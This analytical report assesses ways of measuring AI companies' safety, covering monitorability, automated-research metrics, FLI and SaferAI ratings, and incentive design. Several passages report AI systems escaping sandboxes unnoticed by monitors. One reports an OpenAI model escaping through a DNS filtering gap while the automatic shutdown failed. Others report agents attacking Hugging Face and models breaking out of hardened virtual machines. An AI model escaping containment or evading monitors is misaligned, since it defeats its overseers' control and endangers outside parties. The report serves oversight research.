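One possible measure of success at safety is monitorability, the likelihood that a monitor will catch an AI agent doing something wrong. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

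Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site Ifeng. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. If a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads its written reasoning has less evidence to work with.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused that often in the weakest sandbox too, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

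These results are consistent with Anthropic's own sandbox test, in which Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5, because Anthropic measured how often a model chose to break out, while AISI measured how often one that tried would get away with it. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often each model would break out unnoticed. This is 1.4% of cases for Mythos 5.2 (3.1% × 45%) and up to 5.9% for Mythos 5 (39% × 15%), assuming Mythos 5 was as easy to catch as other earlier models. The newer model does better on this measure unless its awareness of tests hides more than three quarters of its misbehaviour.

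Another group of indicators tracks how much AI research is automated. If AI systems take over most of it, capabilities could advance faster than people can check them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics. The table describes five, with an example of a worrying result for each.

| Metric | What a company would track | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
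| Researchers' time | How staff divide their hours | Less time on review while AI output grows |
| High-stakes decisions | Where AI makes or shapes important choices | Staff approve AI's choices without examining them |
| Oversight retrospectives | Errors that got past human review | More serious errors found late |
| Subversion incidents | Cases of AI systems undermining oversight | More cases per hour of use |
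| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do without asking | Wider permissions without better monitoring |

Chan and colleagues focus mainly on what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 important changes to its systems each week and its staff check 900 of them properly. AI agents then raise the number of changes to 4,000, and AI review tools help staff check 2,000. Staff now check more than twice as many changes as before, but the number left unchecked has risen from 100 to 2,000.

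No single metric is enough. Heavier use of AI in important decisions might be harmless if AI made fewer mistakes than people, but Chan and colleagues would worry if the number of defects in AI-produced research rose at the same time. They suggest that companies start with the easier measures, such as staff surveys, and that governments collect the sensitive ones in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

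Anthropic already tracks the three measures it has proposed for the industry. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also released its methods so that other developers could calculate them. One measure is how a company divides its compute, which Anthropic considers among the easiest inputs to verify. That would matter if developers agreed to slow down together and needed to check on one another.

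Some of Anthropic's earlier figures show how hard it is to measure automation well. Tom's Hardware describes a study in which Claude suggested a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked 129 moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, so the result can't show that Claude has better judgment in general. On a separate task, making training code run faster, Anthropic's models roughly tripled the speed in May 2025 and increased it 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold gain. This is strong evidence of progress on that task, but it doesn't measure how much faster the whole company's research has become.

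METR tried to answer that question with much better access. It could state its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. This is a difficulty with research metrics, because details that would let outsiders check a developer's safety may also help its rivals speed up. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public knowledge of the subject depended almost entirely on what companies volunteered.

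An indicator is most useful if someone has decided in advance how to respond when it reaches a certain level. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that policymakers set thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed a threshold would have reason to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing models (IFP).

Thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic had an early warning threshold for automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. An early warning threshold leaves a company little time to respond if it is still unclear four months later whether its models have crossed it.

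### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped from a training environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. While working on a research question, the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a chatbot outside the company.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI's monitoring system then raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said work would resume once it had confirmed its fixes and finished further tests that tried to break them. It also abandoned that model's training run and planned a new one with better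 alignment.

Containment failed because the environment had a hole in it and the shutdown did not work when OpenAI needed it. OpenAI had already had a warning in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, it announced tighter security and a two-week pause in some of its training (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)). The next escape came about a month later.

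The monitoring, however, detected the escape. A developer with the same flaw and no monitoring might never have learned of it, and would then have had no incident to report and no reason to pause. A ranking that deducted points for reporting incidents or for pausing would place that developer above OpenAI.

The pause was a limited success. OpenAI interrupted work on its best models and gave up the progress of one training run, in a market where a few weeks can decide who leads. It is harder to know how much OpenAI's own caution contributed to the decision, because the announcement came hours after it had disclosed further incidents, and the Hugging Face attack had already led to a Senate investigation. AISI, which has no products to sell, also paused its riskiest hacking tests after its July incident. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access,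 adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test design (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI's response was therefore close to what a public body thought necessary in a similar position.

Much depends on what OpenAI changed during and after the pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Publishing these results helps other developers, who may have the same weaknesses, but it also shows that the September hole was not the only one.

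OpenAI can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. That target is useful because it is testable. But it excludes the time before the order, and most of the delay in September came between the alert and the manual stop. A better measure would be the time from the first forbidden action to the end of the run, which was nearly three hours in September. OpenAI could measure it again in unannounced drills without waiting for another escape.

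## Ratings that compare companies on safety

Few customers, job applicants or legislators have time to read every developer's risk and incident reports. A composite rating reduces how much they need to read by combining many indicators into one grade or score. The best-known rating comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies.

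### From evidence to a grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, military use | B- |
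| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, who has the power to stop a release | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, positions on AI laws | B+ |

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Five of the nine companies answered the survey.

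The staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets. Under the indicator on dangerous capabilities, for example, the sheet describes the biology tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5 and the human scores it used for comparison. The entry for Mistral Large 3 is "Not Mentioned".

Seven outside reviewers read the sheets, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. They graded only the domains they knew about, giving each company one letter grade per domain and weighing the indicators as they saw fit. FLI converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

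Suppose three reviewers give a company's risk assessment a B- (2.7), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0). The domain score is 2.33. If the other five domains each score 2.0, the company's overall score is 2.06, which is a C.

### The July 2026 results

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
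| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The scores are more informative than the letter grades because FLI appears to round down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02, and its grade is still listed as a C+ in one passage of the Index.

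Existential safety is the weakest domain. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for highly capable AI, but graded them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. Some of the criticism reflects contested views about which research will work. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". A panel with more faith in interpretability might have graded the three companies higher, though it would still have had to take the missing strategies into account.

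The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for its safety framework because it remained the most detailed, so a company can lead the ranking while weakening its commitments.

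An average can also hide a serious problem. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, is also facing questions about a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed about 120 children. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including its reported link to the strike. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. Anthropic still had the highest grade for current harms, because military use is only one of nine indicators in that category and its benchmark results were good. The reviewers were also inconsistent, explicitly weighing military work only for Anthropic although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral also pursue defence contracts.

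### Safety frameworks against the standards of other industries

A narrower rating can examine one subject in more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management.

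Under the standard they used, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets pairs of thresholds, one for what a model can do and one for how well its safeguards must work. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through most steps of making a dangerous virus, attempts to get past its safeguards must fail at least 99.9% of the time. If the company can't meet the safeguard threshold, it must stop.

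The researchers turned this standard into 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for moderate detail and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and a second scored governance. Two others then checked the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

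Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 of the United Arab Emirates with 24%. Cohere of Canada came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So although low scores are to be expected when a young industry is held to the standards of much older ones, the companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where the best existing practices combined would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

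This method can show what a company has promised, but not whether it keeps the promise. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests. The criteria also don't assess whether a threshold is appropriate, so a company could earn points for a precise limit set far too high. The scores are partly out of date because they cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company dropped its unilateral commitments.

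California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, because they can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating them. A company that writes "we may consider pausing" scores worse than one that promises to pause, but it is harder to show that it broke its commitment.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not news reports or leaks.

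OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), Anthropic 24 (80%) and Google 23 (77%). Apple came last with 4 (13%), and the average was 53%. The researchers found the least evidence on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Their summary gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but their results section gives 23%. Changing Palantir's score from zero to full marks would account for exactly this difference.

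Yes-or-no questions make the scoring simple, but they can produce odd results. The half of the companies that made no audio or image models automatically got all four points for watermarking. Apple, which does make image models, earned only four points on the whole test. Inflection was one of only two companies to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, although most of the company's staff had left for Microsoft nine months before the cut-off.

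A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did to meet the commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe some security measures. A high score doesn't show that the White House commitments changed what a company did, since it may have been testing its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilling them and require companies to publish it.

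### Do companies score well for safety or for disclosure?

The five companies that answered FLI's survey are the top five in the Index. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers supplied evidence for several others. xAI, which took part in the previous edition, did not answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

This doesn't prove that answering raised anyone's grade by much, because companies with more safety work to describe have more reason to answer. If the ranking left out the information-sharing domain and used only the published letter grades for the other five, Alibaba Cloud would move ahead of Z.ai and every other company would keep its place.

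But disclosure matters in the other domains too. FLI acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. If two developers take identical precautions but only one publishes them, the reviewers might give that one a B for risk assessment and the other an F.

A company that discloses a weakness also gives reviewers something to criticise. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that the testing finished after many employees had begun using the model. The reviewers objected to this delay, but they could not say whether other companies did the same. However, they credited Alibaba Cloud, which had reported an AI agent acting without permission, with handling the problem properly.

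METR thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing confidential examples, and ratings based on public documents could miss similar problems at any developer. None of the three ratings estimates how much risk remains after a company's safety measures, so a high grade is best read as evidence of visible safety practices.

### How far raters agree

FLI keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's lead reflects a consensus. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points. If three reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer could raise OpenAI's score by 0.33 by grading it a full letter higher in every domain, which would nearly close the gap.

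The written comments show that reviewers disagreed. Some found "not much to evaluate" in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. Publishing the grades without the reviewers' names would show how common such disagreements were.

Wang and colleagues did publish their rate of agreement. Two of them scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores before discussing the rest. The companies earned about half the available points, so two people guessing at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect, on questions they had designed to be simple.

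The table compares the results for companies that appear in at least two of the three ratings.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Safety frameworks | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Not included | 18% | 73% |
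| Amazon | Not included | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | Not included | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | Not included | 8% | 43% |

The raters broadly agree. The Index and framework scores have a correlation of about 0.87 for the five companies in both, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 that they are unrelated. The framework and White House scores have a correlation of about 0.85 for eight companies.

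The environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use agree much less than credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

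To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then separate three causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share of the disagreement | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: raters assess the same thing differently | 56% | Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, while an FLI reviewer called it "notorious for kids' safety issues" |
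| Scope: raters assess different things | 38% | FLI considers military use, while Stelling and colleagues do not |
| Weight: raters value the same things differently | 6% | One reviewer may care more about outside testing than another |

If AI safety ratings work the same way, raters will resolve little by arguing about the right weights. They would do more good by agreeing on what counts as evidence that a company protects children or secures its models.

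Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a company that scored high in one category tended to get high scores from the same agency in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Anthropic leads five of FLI's six domains. It may be better in all five, but a reviewer who already thinks of Anthropic as careful could read ambiguous evidence in its favour. FLI could test this by having some reviewers grade documents with the company names removed, although experts would recognise many of the documents.

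The higher correlations among AI ratings don't show that the ratings are more accurate, because all three rely heavily on the same kind of public documents and can share the same mistakes. FLI also took the structure of its safety-framework domain, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI. And the samples are tiny compared with 924 companies.

Credit raters eventually learn whether they were right, because borrowers repay or default. In a later article, also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings will keep diverging because no single measurable outcome exists to check them against. AI safety raters have incidents to learn from, but the disasters they worry about most have not happened. Their ratings can still be useful, since Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores carry useful information despite the noise. They oppose standardising ESG scores, because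 that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

### Who pays the raters, and what companies reply

Credit rating agencies have a reason to be generous because the companies they rate pay them. FLI is funded by donors and does not charge AI developers for its grades. Its largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, and xAI, which he later founded, still did not receive a good grade.

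Any bias is more likely to be towards alarm. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks for donations on its home page and links to campaigns such as Protect What's Human, and low grades help make the case for both. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement FLI organised against building superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share FLI's strong concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which sponsored SB 53, and the panel criticised OpenAI for opposing that law. FLI doesn't reveal who graded which domain.

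These interests are a better reason to doubt how low the grades are than to doubt the ranking, since a pessimistic panel would presumably give every company lower grades. SaferAI had a more specific conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this, and readers can check their reasons for each score.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy such models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is a risk in itself.

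The objection is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is hardly possible once anyone can download the model. But the objection doesn't explain an F in five domains. Mistral could publish a safety framework without restricting downloads of its models, and it promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish one.

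Chinese companies may have less reason to publish voluntary rules of their own, because Chinese law requires security assessments before many AI services launch. FLI gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this, but FLI still concluded that leaving safety to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. That would be a benefit, but the evidence so far is mixed, because the four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause while FLI was grading them.

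### Safety grades and valuation

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division, Alibaba Cloud and xAI belong to larger businesses, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral are the only Western companies in the Index with their own valuations.

When FLI stopped collecting evidence in June, the two rankings matched. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when its latest funding round closed in March. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the first $110 billion of that round, announced in February, valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, or $840 billion after it. Mistral was far behind, and even in September it was worth a little over €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

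The match was recent, however. In February, when OpenAI made that announcement, Anthropic was worth $380 billion, less than half of OpenAI's valuation. FLI had already placed Anthropic first in December 2025, and the order of its safety grades stayed the same while the order of the valuations reversed. By November, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), still below Anthropic's lowest fully diluted value after its listing.

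Three companies are too few to show a pattern, because two unrelated rankings of three will match completely by chance one time in six. Adding Z.ai, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek would make five companies at most.

Even a strong correlation would not show that safety makes a company valuable. A rich developer can hire people to write a detailed framework, answer FLI's questions and publish long reports on its models. It can also afford better safeguards. In both cases, the money would lead to the good grade. Having leading models could also raise both a company's value and its grade, because such models attract investors and give the company more dangers to test for.

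Even a rich company scores well only if it is willing to do the safety work and publish it. Apple came last in the White House study despite being one of the richest companies in the world, and G42's framework scored higher than those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon.

Following the same companies over time would be a better test than ranking them once. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's grade stayed at C+ while its valuation more than doubled, and OpenAI's grade slipped while its valuation rose. Neither case suggests that investors were paying for better safety grades. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can also check how its share price moves in the hours after FLI publishes a new edition. A sharp move after an unexpected grade would suggest that investors care about the Index. If the price didn't move, the result would be harder to interpret, because investors may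 have already read the documents the reviewers based their grades on.

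## Building a scorecard that resists gaming

If an outsider measures an AI company once, without warning, the result mostly reflects what the company was already doing. If pay, funding or reputation then depends on that measure, the company has a reason to raise its score in the easiest way it can find, which may not improve what the outsider cares about.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. In Britain, for example, growth in the money supply had seemed to predict inflation, so in 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government made targets for it central to economic policy. The pattern broke down, partly because the government had also deregulated the banks, and ministers abandoned the targets later in the decade.

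The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a figure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. He thought President Nixon's crackdown on crime had mainly changed the crime statistics, because police left some crimes out and moved others into less serious categories. An AI company whose managers lose their bonuses over serious incidents could similarly lower its count by calling a serious incident minor or by searching fewer logs.

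A score can also mislead when nobody cheats. Suppose ten developers are equally safe, but each one's score has a random error, typically about 5 points. On average, the highest score will be nearly 8 points too high, so a donor who rewards the top developer is rewarding luck.

### A worker with two tasks

Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores have long argued that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned this worry into a mathematical model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

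Suppose an engineer will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she splits them between building a product and checking that it is safe. Her manager can count the features she builds but can't see how carefully she checks. The product needs both, so the value of her work is the hours of building multiplied by the hours of checking. On a fixed salary she splits her time evenly, as her manager asks, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400. If the manager offers a bonus for each feature, she spends all her time building. Even if the bonus persuades her to work 50 hours, the value is 50 × 0 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom proved that in cases like this the best contract has no bonus, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

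Most jobs are less extreme. In a simplified version of the model, each unit of building is worth $1 to the company and each unit of checking is worth *v* dollars. The engineer gets a bonus of *w* dollars per unit of building and, through better chances of promotion, about *s* dollars per unit of checking. If she builds *x* units and checks *y* units, the effort costs her (*x*² + *y*²)/2 + *kxy*. The number *k* is 0 if the tasks don't interfere with each other and close to 1 if they compete strongly. The bonus that produces the most value, after subtracting the cost of her effort, is:

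*w* = 1 − *k*(*v* − *s*)

A higher bonus leads the engineer to build more, and the company gains 1 − *w* on each extra unit. But each extra unit of building displaces *k* units of checking, each worth *v* − *s* more than the engineer received for it. At the best bonus, the gain from one more unit of building equals the loss from the checking it displaces.

If *k* is 0.5, *v* is $1.50 and *s* is 50 cents, the best bonus is 50 cents, although building is worth $1. At that bonus the engineer does a third of a unit of each task, which nets 67 cents of value. If the bonus is $1, she builds one unit and checks nothing, which nets 50 cents.

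Suppose that $1 of the $1.50 benefit from checking goes to people outside the company. A company that counts only its own benefit sets *v* at 50 cents and concludes that the best bonus is the full $1. With that bonus, the engineer does no checking.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested assigning the tasks to different people, so that those with easily measured jobs get strong incentives and those with hard-to-measure jobs get fixed pay. An AI company could pay its salespeople commission and its safety reviewers a salary. This works only if the reviewers can stop a release, because the rest of the company will be pushing harder to release.

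### Safety staff who own shares

A salary isn't fixed if much of it comes in shares. Suppose a safety reviewer holds $5 million of shares in a developer worth $1.5 trillion, which is one 300,000th of the company. If her extra work adds $1 million to the company's value, her shares gain about $3, so they hardly affect her everyday choices. But if she blocks a release and the company's value falls by 2%, she loses $100,000. Share-based pay therefore puts the most pressure on her in the few decisions where her independence matters most.

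Shares also give her a reason to prevent accidents that would damage the company, but she can't lose more than her $5 million, no matter how many people are hurt.

Shares can also discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the threat and said it had never carried it out.

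One remedy is to pay cash rather than shares to the people who approve releases, for the same reason that Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Another is to make executives wait several years after a release before they can sell their shares, so that some of the harm has time to appear.

Microsoft ties part of its executives' pay to security. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into American officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and a government review blamed the company's security failures. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual part of each senior leader's annual bonus would depend on their cybersecurity work, as judged by the board's compensation committee. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

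A committee's judgment is harder to game than a count of breaches, because executives can't improve it just by reporting fewer. But outsiders can't check the judgment, and the money at stake is small compared with the rest of an executive's pay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his 2024 cash bonus because of the company's security problems, and he received $5.2 million, about half of what he would have got otherwise. His total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million, including about $71 million in shares. Cybersecurity is also only part of AI safety, because a model can cause harm without a security breach.

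### Three ways to combine the scores

Even if every measure is honest, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Consider three invented companies, scored out of 100.

| Company | Commerce | Safety | Mission | Total if commerce counts for 50%, the others 25% each | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 50 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| C | 40 | 85 | 70 | 58.8 | 65.0 |

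Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the scores can choose the winner. With half the weight on commerce, the order is A, B, C. Equal weights reverse that order to C, B, A. If commerce counts for 40% and the other two categories for 30% each, B comes first with 63 points, ahead of C with 62.5 and A with 60.

The main objection to a weighted sum is that a company can make up for poor safety with high sales. Under the first set of weights, A could let its safety score fall from 30 to 20 and keep its total by gaining 5 points on commerce. The people exposed to the extra danger would get nothing from those sales. But a weighted sum does require raters to state how much of one thing they would trade for another, which people who rank companies by instinct never have to do.

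Multiplying the scores instead of adding them makes a low score harder to offset. The United Nations switched to this method for its Human Development Index in 2010. The cube root of the three scores multiplied together is 51.3 for A, 63.2 for B and 62.0 for C, so B wins with the weights still equal.

**Minimum standards** go further, because a minimum safety score of 50 removes A however much it earns. But the results depend heavily on where the line is set. A company that scores 49 has a strong reason to dispute its score, while one that scores 51 has no reason to improve. A minimum of 50 on all three measures would also remove C, the safest company, because of its weak sales.

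Companies can exploit measurement error to pass a minimum score. Suppose the minimum is 50, a company's true safety score is 45, and each assessment has a typical error of 5 points. The company has about a 16% chance of passing a single assessment. If it can commission four and publish only the best, its chance is about 50%. Assessors should therefore register every attempt before it starts and publish all the results.

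A **dashboard** shows the three scores side by side without merging them. No company in the table beats another on every measure, so the dashboard does not rank them, and an investor and a regulator can reasonably choose different companies. The objection is that many readers want one answer and will look only at the most familiar number, probably sales. Each company can also advertise its best score.

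The best scorecard probably sets a minimum for safety and uses a dashboard for everything else. Customers and investors can decide for themselves how to trade price against quality or risk against return, but they shouldn't be able to accept a danger on other people's behalf.

### Why a mission needs machinery

Gadinis argues that sincere founders and an unusual board can protect Anthropic's mission but can't fulfil it. He thinks a company also needs a way to set rules for contested questions, apply them to real decisions, and monitor how well it did. He gives Anthropic credit for the first two, citing its early safety framework and its clear reasons for holding back Mythos, but considers it vulnerable on monitoring.

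Gadinis's reason is that companies often hide their failures. At Enron and FTX, insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes because Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis also sees a commercial reason to fix this, since Anthropic's largest clients include banks, insurers and drugmakers, and its business with them depends on trust.

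Figures backed by records are the easiest to verify. An auditor could check a company's incident count against its logs, much as auditors check revenue against invoices. This would catch a company that left out incidents it knew about, but it would not find incidents that the company's monitoring had missed.

It also helps to choose a measure before anyone knows the result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the previous autumn. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The definition covers clearly specified tasks, done under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI may well have met it, but the result would have been more convincing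 if an outsider had chosen the tasks and the pass mark in advance. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report has a similar weakness, because the company both defines and assesses its own success.

If a measure is fixed early, the company knows what to game. Schools deal with this by publishing the syllabus but not the exam questions, and a safety assessor could do the same.

Some evidence is available only inside the company, so assessors need to work there. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators used to get only the finished model, shortly before its release. But the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors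 cover every system and how staff respond to an alarm.

Evaluators with this kind of access still need definite claims to check, but Cotra observes that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes centring evaluations on such claims. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert human control during internal use. A single well-documented case would disprove this, while a statement that the company takes safety seriously is almost impossible to disprove.

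### What evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

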